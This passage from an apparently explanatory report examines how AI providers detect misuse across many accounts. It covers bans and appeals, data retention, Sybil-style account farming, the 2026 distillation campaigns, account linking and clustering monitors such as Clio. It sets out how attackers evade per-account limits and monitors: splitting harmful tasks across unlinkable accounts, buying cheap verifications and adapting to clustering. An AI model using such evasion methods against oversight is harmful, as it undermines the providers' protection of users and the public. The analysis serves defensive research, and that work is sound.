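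False alarms fall more heavily on people who work with dangerous subjects, although the calculation assumes they fall evenly on everyone. A toxicologist, for example, asks about poisons all day. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their queries, they have a 56% chance of reaching five flags within 100 queries. Adjusting for volume doesn't help, because the classifier is reacting to their subject. OpenAI runs separate programmes that give approved life scientists and security specialists less restricted access.

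### Bans, appeals and complaints

Anthropic publishes its ban counts every six months, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The table also includes figures from earlier editions, starting with *Platform Security* (2025). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
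| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, so it's unclear how many followed a search for jailbreaks, spam or a sign-up from an unsupported country.

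The reversals don't show how many bans were mistaken either. If every mistake led to a successful appeal, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of all the accounts it banned. If the people who never appealed were innocent as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably much too high, since somebody who has opened hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. But an honest user may also move to a competitor instead of appealing, and a reviewer may reject a justified appeal.

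No AI Lockout, a user campaign, wants each appeal to lead to a real review, a stated reason and a way to regain access. It argues that people who can attract public attention sometimes get their cases reconsidered, while others can only fill in a form.

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes users who reported in October 2026 that they lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic said it checks identities for security and legal compliance, but it didn't publicly address the individual cases or confirm that nationality was the cause.

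A ban does more harm when one account covers many services. In November 2026, a developer lost his whole Google account while trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that other developers began to wonder whether it was safe to use Google's AI models on their main accounts, which may also hold their email and photos. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed a system that looks for hijacked accounts. Google said that when someone misuses one of its AI services, it disables only that service, and only after a warning.

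Safety and security researchers are especially likely to be flagged by mistake because their work can look like an attack. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards may flag legitimate research and that it is still adjusting them. It expects them to affect only a small part of its traffic, but that part may include much of a security researcher's work. OpenAI advises people whose requests it blocks to narrow the request and leave out unnecessary details. They can contact support if it keeps blocking clearly harmless work.

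Restrictions that users can't see are harder to contest. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request on national security grounds (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Without such a notice, a researcher testing a model could unknowingly record a weaker model's answers.

### What monitoring loses when providers keep no data

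OpenAI normally keeps business customers' queries and answers, along with the classifier's verdicts, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't allow this, so approved customers can have zero data retention, under which the provider discards the content once it has answered.

Zero retention removes only part of the monitoring, because a provider can still run a classifier on each query and store the result. Anthropic does so to enforce its rules, and OpenAI still limits access when a zero-retention customer passes its thresholds for suspicious hacking activity. The stored state $S$ in the formula for stateful safeguards is then just a list of classifier results. The provider can count the flags in this list, but it can't find fifty near-copies of a question that the classifier didn't flag, or write a summary of the account. Wrongly flagged customers are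 also worse off, because nobody at the provider can look up what they asked.

Anthropic decided in June 2026 that this was not enough for its strongest models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it keeps queries and answers for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention, because some attacks, such as jailbreak searches, become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. But a small group of approved reviewers can open one when, for instance, an automatic system has flagged it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under this rule, including Claude Fable 5.2.

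Even 30 days of records may be too few to catch a patient attacker, because someone who sends one suspicious query every five weeks never has two in the same 30-day record. Anthropic can keep flagged material longer, but this helps only if the classifier flagged the earlier queries.

Both companies have since designed systems in which the customer stores the data and the provider's software searches it for patterns. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected violation, which it can use to decide on a penalty. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that a customer who appeals can choose to share the conversations concerned.

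In Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the system requires no review by Anthropic's employees. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers must now find people to handle the alerts. The arrangement suits a bank worried about a stolen key or a rogue employee. It offers less protection if the customer is the attacker, so preventing misuse depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts.

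Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models for their own internal business applications. Its classifiers and bans still apply to those customers, but it has no stored conversations to search for repeated attacks.

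## What happens when one attacker uses many accounts?

Caps, flags and bans apply to individual accounts, but one attacker, whether a person or a company, may have thousands of accounts. The controls then work only if extra accounts are expensive or the provider can tell which ones belong to the same attacker.

### Why one user can pass as many

Douceur named the problem and set out its basic theory in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He studied peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do work for each other with nobody in charge. Such a network might keep copies of a file on five computers so that one dishonest owner can't destroy it. This fails if all five are the same computer under different names. Douceur calls the real party an entity and each name it uses an identity, and he asks how anyone who sees only identities could count the entities.

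Without an authority to vouch for them, the only direct test is a task that one entity couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But the task must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If that participant has resources $r_M$ and the attacker has $r_f$, the attacker can pass as

$$g = \left\lfloor \frac{r_f}{r_M} \right\rfloor$$

identities. If an old phone can pass the test, a server with a thousand times its computing power can pass as a thousand users. Even this limit holds only when everyone takes the test at the same moment. If newcomers take it one at a time, the attacker solves one puzzle after another and can collect any number of identities.

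The network could instead let existing members vouch for new ones. But if each newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, ten dishonest members can vouch for as many invented members as they like. Douceur concludes that in a large network only a trusted authority that certifies identities can rule out the attack.

A company that runs a hosted model can refuse anyone, but it sees only accounts, not the people behind them. When it asks for a phone number or a credit card, it relies on phone companies and banks to make these hard to get in bulk. Douceur warns that relying on others to vouch for identities can fail because of changes made elsewhere. His example was a storage system that identified computers by their internet addresses. A proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have made that identification less reliable.

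A check at sign-up also has the same weakness as puzzles that newcomers solve one at a time, because the attacker can pass it for one account and then move on to the next. A refundable deposit would be harder to get around. If the provider held $50 for as long as each account stayed open, 1,000 accounts would tie up $50,000. However, the deposit would also keep out some honest people with little money.

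### A cost model

Suppose an attack needs $N$ queries, an account costs $c$, and each account yields $q$ queries before the provider caps or bans it. The accounts then cost

$$C = c \left\lceil \frac{N}{q} \right\rceil .$$

The table applies this to an attack of 250,000 queries. The prices and yields are invented.

| Queries per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
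| 1,000 | 250 | $250 | $5,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 |

If a provider makes accounts 20 times as expensive and stops them 20 times as early, the attacker's cost rises 400-fold, because the two factors multiply.

The queries also cost money. At one cent each, 250,000 queries cost $2,500, ten times the price of the cheapest set of accounts. Accounts cost more than queries only when $c/q$, the account cost per query, exceeds the price of a query. In the table, $c/q$ ranges from a tenth of a cent to 40 cents.

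Under this model, a short attack costs little. A jailbreak search of 500 queries needs ten accounts at 50 queries each, which cost $200 even at the higher price. A harmful task split into a dozen requests might need only a dozen accounts, each sending one request.

### What accounts sell for

Most real prices are lower than both of the invented ones. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, tracked a grey market that sells phone verifications for fake accounts on more than 500 websites and apps. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification cost an average of 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia in the year to July 2025. The average was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, which the researchers attributed to SIM card prices and photo ID rules.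 Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

At the US price, the 250 accounts in the first row of the table would cost $65, and the 5,000 in the second row would cost $1,300. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's image defence forced its most effective attacker to use 97 accounts, which would cost $25 at the same price. These prices support the decision by Blacklight's designers to treat accounts as almost free.

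Some purchases don't work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. At 26 cents a try, a 21% success rate means about $1.24 per working account.

These prices are only a rough guide to what an account with an AI provider costs, because they cover only the phone check and a paid account also needs a means of payment. High prices in one country give little protection to a provider that accepts customers from many countries, since an attacker can buy accounts where they are cheapest.

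### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Copying a model takes far more queries than a typical jailbreak search, so a company that wants to do it without permission has good reason to use many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using many accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns focused on Claude's coding, reasoning and tool use.

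Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Google also reported a campaign that sent over 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

A larger campaign followed from 22 April to 5 June. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba had exchanged over 28.8 million messages with Claude through about 25,000 fake accounts, as the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) reports.

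OpenAI's case was smaller, with even less traffic per account. The attackers were after the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI keeps hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the peak as 16,000 queries from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

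The last two columns of the table are calculated from the companies' figures.

| Campaign | Queries | Accounts or users | Queries per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported by Anthropic in February | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 | no dates given |
| Alibaba-linked, reported by Anthropic in June | over 28.8 million | about 25,000 | about 1,150 | about 26 |
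| Reported by OpenAI, 24–25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 4 | about 2 |

Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, according to Anthropic. If that means fewer than a thousand, its accounts averaged over 3,400 queries each, at least five times the average across all three companies.

### Why limits on each account miss this traffic

An account that sends 26 queries a day is far below the published limits, which run to thousands of requests a minute. A person typing one message a minute would send 26 in less than half an hour.

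A much tighter cap would have delayed the Alibaba-linked campaign without stopping it. Its 25,000 accounts together sent about 640,000 queries a day for 45 days. With a cap of ten queries a day per account, they could have sent 250,000 a day, and the campaign would have taken 115 days. The attacker would have needed 39,000 more accounts to finish in 45 days, which would cost about $10,000 at the US price of a phone verification. The same cap would make the model useless for a programmer who uses an AI agent.

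Counting flags doesn't help much either. If a provider acts on an account's fifth flag, as in the earlier example, a user who sends four queries never reaches the threshold, even if the classifier flags all four. Lowering the threshold to one flag would catch those users, but it would also catch every honest customer who sets off a false alarm.

Banning accounts one by one also does little if the attacker can replace them. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. If a provider bans a tenth of a network's accounts every day and the attacker replaces each one in six hours, the network loses only about 2.5% of its capacity. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

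A per-account limit would have worked better against the more heavily used accounts, such as Moonshot's. It also forces an attacker to spread traffic across more accounts, which may leave more evidence that the accounts are linked.

### How providers link accounts

To connect accounts, providers look at metadata, the information that comes with a query apart from its text. Metadata includes when the query arrived, the internet address it came from and how the customer paid.

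In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic noticed that accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. It then used metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Moonshot's campaign used several types of account, which made it harder to recognise as one operation, but metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

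Signals such as a shared credit card can link two accounts even when content classifiers fail because every query looks harmless. The accounts may also send similar queries, which is separate evidence of a link.

The difficulty is that a large provider has a huge number of accounts to compare. With $M$ accounts there are

$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2}$$

pairs, or about 50 trillion for ten million accounts. If two unrelated accounts match on some signal with a probability of one in a million, the provider will find about 50 million false matches. If it requires a match on two such signals, and the signals are independent, about 50 remain.

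The signals that link accounts often aren't independent. Students at one university may share an internet address, work at the same hours and pay through the same department. A payment card is stronger evidence than an address, but a parent may pay for three children's accounts. A provider therefore has to consider what the accounts share and how many honest customers share the same thing before it treats them as one user.

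Linking accounts to each other is also easier than proving who runs them. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions and describes the kinds of evidence, but doesn't publish the underlying records. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and left open whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and cited security as its reason for withholding more. Proof of who runs the accounts matters less for stopping an attack than for making a public accusation, because a provider can ban a group of accounts without knowing whose they are.

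### The US agencies' advisory and the replies

The US government took up the companies' complaints. ASIS International reports that a White House memo in April 2026 accused China of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to copy American models. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. According to the agencies, the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies deliberately spread the work over several providers and platforms so that nobody would see all of it.

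The agencies recommend that AI companies look for unusual accounts and networks as well as unusual queries. The signs they list include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions that are used far more than expected for their price. Both signs would help against heavily used accounts, but an account that sends 26 queries a day would show neither.

They also advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, so that the copies turn out worse. Unlike a ban, this gives the attacker no signal to switch accounts. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it and couldn't appeal. The unannounced downgrades that Anthropic agreed in June to disclose had the same problem.

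China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September, saying they lacked a factual and legal basis. It also described distillation as a widely used and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Johnson asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's accusation, but the article contains no answer from the company.

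The ministry is right about the technique. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI has offered its customers tools for distillation, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out. The dispute is over whether these companies had permission and whether they did what the agencies describe. Because distillation has legitimate uses, a provider also can't assume that every customer who collects many answers is stealing.

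### Checking customers' identities

Identity checks raise $c$, the price of an account. The higher prices in Japan and Australia suggest that they can raise it substantially, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of photo ID from that of expensive SIM cards. Phone verification for 25,000 accounts would cost about $123,000 at the Japanese price and $6,500 at the American price. The Japanese price would deter most individuals, but a company that can pay for 28.8 million queries might accept it, since the queries would cost $288,000 at one cent each.

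If an authority gave everyone exactly one identity, a strict check could in theory stop people from opening a second account under another name, rather than just making it more expensive. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring one identity per person. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive for a service with millions of users. The authority must also detect and cancel lost or stolen identities.

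A provider can limit the burden by asking only some customers for documents. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. A provider can also require identification only above a certain volume, so that someone who asks a few questions a day can remain anonymous. The threshold would have to be very low to affect the campaigns of 2026. With a threshold of 20 queries a day, the attacker behind the Alibaba-linked traffic could have avoided identification and kept up the same pace by using 32,000 accounts instead of 25,000.

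Identity checks reduce honest users' privacy. If a provider keeps copies of passports alongside records of what people asked about their health or their marriage, a leak would do great harm. The provider can reduce the risk by having another company check the document and report only whether it was valid, but that company then holds the sensitive data. Some people have no suitable document, and others may lose access because of the one they have, as the users with Russian papers said they had.

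Identity checks also establish only who a customer is. Whether that customer should have access is up to the provider or the law. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal, according to 台灣產經新聞網. Those subsidiaries could pass an identity check without lying about who they are.

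### Banning whole networks

OpenAI now bans linked accounts together. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that these bans affect thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and that the numbers rose sharply over the summer. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI says it wants copiers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost.

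A simple calculation shows why group bans can be so much more effective. Suppose the provider has a probability $h$ of detecting any one account on a given day, independently of the others. An account on its own lasts $1/h$ days on average. If the provider can link $A$ accounts and bans them all when it detects one, they last

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-h)^A}$$

days. With $h = 0.001$, a single account lasts 1,000 days, while a network of 1,000 linked accounts lasts about 1.6 days. At 26 queries a day, the average yield $q$ falls from 26,000 queries per account to about 41. If the provider can link the accounts only in groups of ten, each group lasts about 100 days, so most of the benefit depends on how completely it can trace the network.

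Mistakes multiply in the same way. If one in a hundred accounts in a weekly ban of 20,000 belongs to an honest user, 200 people lose access that week. Long chains of links between accounts are especially risky. One account may share a card with a second, which shares an office network with a third, whose owner doesn't know the first account's owner. A provider can reduce the damage by banning only the accounts with direct evidence against them and slowing the rest until somebody has reviewed them, although this also gives an attacker more time.

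How quickly defenders respond also matters, because banning accounts can't recover answers the attacker has already saved. OpenAI's July case lasted about four weeks from the first low-level activity to the final disruption, and the number of suspicious users nearly quadrupled in its last few days.

OpenAI has also moved some of the checking to intermediaries. Since 20 November 2026, a company that wants to resell direct access to OpenAI's models has needed its approval in advance, according to 日本時事新聞. A business that uses a model inside its own app doesn't need approval. This gives OpenAI fewer parties to investigate, but makes it harder for small resellers to enter the market.

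### Sharing evidence between companies

Even a provider that links accounts well sees only its own customers. If an attacker divides 25,000 accounts equally among five providers, each provider has 5,000 to find, and a payment method used once at each won't look unusual to any of them. The agencies therefore want model companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. Anthropic and OpenAI already share technical signs of attacks with other companies. OpenAI passed on information about the July campaign to groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

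Competition law may limit this cooperation. The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that companies are unsure how much antitrust guidance lets them share. Rivals that agree on whom to refuse service could also use that agreement to shut out a legitimate competitor. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) tries to raise awareness of unauthorised distillation without discouraging the authorised kind, but the companies that decide which distillation to authorise also compete with the customers they may refuse.

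*AI Distillation Attacks*, by the policy research group IAPS, argues that the industry's own defences are necessary but insufficient and that governments should intervene. OpenAI supports legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign parties that copy American models. Sanctions could deter a company with overseas business more than losing some cheap accounts would, but they also need firmer proof of who was responsible than banning accounts does.

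Sharing information between companies also reduces customers' privacy. Hashing phone numbers before exchanging them offers weak protection, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and anyone who knows the hashing method can hash them all and look for a match. Sharing the address of a server used in an attack reveals much less about individual customers.

A mistaken entry on a shared list could also lock someone out of several services at once. Even if they successfully appealed to one company, the others would have to learn of the correction and act on it.

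## Can a provider recognise one attack spread over many accounts?

An attacker who uses a different payment card and IP address for each account may leave no metadata that links the accounts. The provider can still group similar queries across accounts and check whether any group looks like a single attack.

Some misuse is hard to see without linking activity across accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic described an app studio in China that used throwaway accounts to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles on Claude. The profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and no single exchange revealed the deception. A single account can also have many users behind it. Anthropic found one account that belonged to a reseller, who passed on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

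### How an online monitor groups queries

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups queries while users wait for their answers. Their motivating cases included a 2025 hacking campaign against thirty targets, in which attackers gave Claude "small, seemingly innocent" tasks in separate sessions. Anthropic later recognised the campaign by combining evidence from those sessions.

For each new query, the monitor takes the conversation so far and works through five steps:

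1. A content classifier that sees only this conversation gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, much as the 2019 defence did for images.
3. The monitor compares this vector with the centre of every existing cluster, or group of similar conversations, and picks the closest.
4. If the two are similar enough, the conversation joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
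5. If the cluster has collected enough suspicious material, a second language model reads the conversation alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow the query.

In symbols, let $e_t$ be the new vector and $c_1, \dots, c_M$ the centres of the $M$ clusters. The closest cluster is

$$j^\star = \arg\max_{j} \langle e_t, c_j \rangle ,$$

where the brackets stand for a standard measure of similarity between two vectors. The conversation joins cluster $j^\star$ if $\langle e_t, c_{j^\star} \rangle$ is at least a threshold $\tau$.

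Brown and colleagues' monitor adds up the highest suspicion scores in a cluster to decide whether to send it to the second model. Suppose it counts the top five scores and sends the cluster on at a total of 2. Five conversations from five accounts that score 0.45 each reach 2.25, although the classifier would have allowed every one of them. A thousand requests for pancake recipes that score 0.01 each reach only 0.05, because only five scores count. Sending every cluster above a set size would be simpler, but popular homework questions would then take up much of the second model's time. A single query can also go straight to the second model if its own score is high but not high enough for a refusal.

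Like other monitoring that adds up a classifier's scores, the monitor still misses an attack whose parts all score close to zero.

The second model is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a query merely because it mentions a software flaw.

Clustering reduces the computation needed to check each new conversation. If a million past conversations fall into 5,000 clusters, each new conversation needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Computation per query and storage both grow roughly in proportion to the number of clusters. In the tests, about 99% of queries took hardly any longer than with the classifier alone, and the rest had to wait for the second model.

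### What the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on hacking exercises like those in security competitions. The attacker, a weaker model, solved none of ten hard exercises alone. It solved 37% to 40% of them when it divided the work among copies of GPT-5.2 that each saw only their own part.

The researchers mixed 50 such attacks into recorded conversations in which AI agents wrote software or used websites. They included either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, and repeated the test five times with new harmless conversations.

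| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Classifier alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Classifier alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering caught more attacks than the classifier alone, with about the same number of false alarms. At a more sensitive setting, with 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, clustering caught 85% of attacks while refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations. The classifier alone had to refuse 9% of harmless conversations to catch as many attacks.

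An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its queries, though by then the attacker may have done much of the work. At that more sensitive setting, the study's measure of delay fell by nearly a third, from 37.2 attack steps to 25.4. This is partly because the monitor caught more attacks, since a missed attack counts as a delay equal to its full length.

Even at 1.47%, the lowest false-positive rate in the table, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them. Attacks are also probably much rarer in real traffic than one conversation in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of clustering shrinks as harmless traffic grows. A provider might therefore use the result to choose which conversations to investigate, and refuse queries automatically only in the clearest cases.

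The test was also easier than real monitoring in one respect, because it treated all the hacking exercises as forbidden and the harmless traffic was mostly ordinary software and web work. On a real service, similar requests can come from students who are learning or from people hired to test a company's defences. But both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a current model might judge better.

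### Anthropic's Clio

Anthropic built an earlier clustering tool, Clio, to learn how people use Claude without having employees read their conversations. Clio sorts a stored batch of conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), whereas Brown and colleagues' monitor handles queries as they arrive.

A language model first extracts several features of each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of turns. Clio turns a written feature, such as the topic, into a vector and groups the vectors with k-means. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Another model names the clusters, and Clio groups the clusters into broader categories. An analyst can open "Writing", for example, and find a cluster called "Formulaic content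 generation for SEO" (text meant to rank well in search engines). The analyst can also sort the clusters by the other features.

To protect privacy, Clio normally deletes clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy protections, gives the example of deleting clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Such a rule would also delete a harmful task split into a dozen requests. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it removes the minimum cluster size and lets a small number of authorised employees trace the results to individual accounts.

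Clio found several groups of accounts that broke Anthropic's rules together. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules on its own, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't ban an account for a single violation of that kind, but it removed these because they were coordinated. A search for matching text would have missed some of the accounts Clio found.

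Tamkin and colleagues estimate that sorting 100,000 conversations with Clio costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That test measured how well Clio sorts ordinary topics, so it gives little evidence of how well Clio would detect disguised attacks.

Clio can also reveal mistakes in content classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how worrying the conversations in each cluster were, and compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also missed many translations of sexually explicit text.

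Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single extreme case. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that bans based only on clusters could affect innocent users. They said in 2024 that Anthropic didn't ban accounts automatically on that basis.

Anthropic has since combined Clio with content classifiers and account summaries to find and ban the people behind several misuse cases, according to its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), also from Anthropic, lists Clio among the methods for monitoring traffic beyond single queries and accounts. To detect copying campaigns, Anthropic now uses purpose-built classifiers as well as metadata.

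### When honest users ask the same thing

As with the image defences, the provider must choose how similar queries have to be to count as a match. Suppose it forbids fake reviews, and one person uses four accounts to request praise for the same hotel. Two real guests also ask for help reviewing their own stays. The provider scores each request by its similarity to the centre of the cluster, where 1 means identical. The attacker's requests score 0.95, 0.93, 0.78 and 0.74, and the guests' score 0.85 and 0.76. The provider reviews any cluster with at least three requests.

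| Similarity required | Attacker's requests in the cluster | Guests' requests in the cluster | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | No |
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | Yes |

The strictest setting splits the attack, and the provider never reviews it. The loosest setting groups the whole attack together but also includes both guests. No threshold separates the attacker's requests from the guests', because one guest's request is closer to the centre than two of the attacker's. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* describes the same two errors for harmful tasks split into harmless requests.

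If the provider blocks the whole cluster, it also blocks the guests. Brown and colleagues' monitor avoids some of this harm by checking each new query against the evidence in the cluster, but a happy guest's request for a glowing review may look just like the attacker's.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied this question with about a million real chatbot messages. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework problem before a deadline, and a company's software may send near-identical queries from several accounts. A monitor has to tolerate harmless groups like these, so it can catch an attack only if the attack stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group of the week.

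Khilar also derives a limit for the worst case, in which a harmless group behaves exactly like the attack. If such a group appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks, then

$$\text{chance of catching the attack in a given week} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If a class of students produces the same query pattern as the attack in one week out of five, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the provider can catch the attack at most 5% of the time. A better embedding model wouldn't help, because the queries don't differ.

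In Khilar's tests, 50 accounts tried to copy a model while each sent no more queries than a typical user. Khilar developed a monitor on earlier data, then ran it once on 17 later weeks. It caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of those weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without an attack. In the earlier tests, monitors that looked at one account at a time caught almost no campaigns.

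These results come from small groups of users, with the attacker controlling 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both worked well and kept false alarms low. On a service with ten million accounts, a network of 25,000, like the one in the Alibaba-linked campaign, would make up only 0.25%.

The monitor also couldn't tell copying from some legitimate work. When honest groups ran a standard set of maths problems from three or ten accounts, as a company might to compare models, they set off the alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks. A provider therefore needs somebody to ask such customers what they are doing before it bans anyone.

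Harmless traffic also changes over time, so the provider has to keep updating its threshold. Khilar used early weeks of traffic to set a threshold that would give false alarms 1% of the time, but it gave them in 12% of later weeks.

### Attackers who adapt

Brown and colleagues had six people attack successive versions of their monitor for two months. The attackers could see its suspicion scores and which cluster each query joined, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. Some attacks were split among neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and old ambiguous queries stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers then changed the monitor to consider several related clusters at once and to discard duplicates.

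In the exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, which it wasn't designed to detect, because attackers reused variations of the same jailbreak under different names. It flagged harmful queries more often as related activity built up across sessions, so switching accounts didn't stop these attackers' earlier activity from counting against them.

In a later test by Sabolić and colleagues, a clustering monitor cut the success rate of one standard jailbreak search from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%, but attackers who adapted to the monitor succeeded up to 100% of the time. Clustering therefore helps against people who use existing attacks unchanged, and it makes other attackers do extra work. A provider can't rely on it to stop an attacker who expects it, and it will help less if adapted attacks become as easy to obtain as the standard ones.

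Khilar's results for copying campaigns are more mixed. When the attacker made the campaign look more like ordinary traffic, the best of three monitors still caught it in 50% to 96% of weeks, while the other two caught nothing. All three missed the campaign that Khilar designed to be as hard to detect as possible.

A disguise that leaves some difference from ordinary traffic may only delay detection. Let $D$ measure how much evidence an average week of the attack gives the provider. With a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the best possible test needs about

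$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

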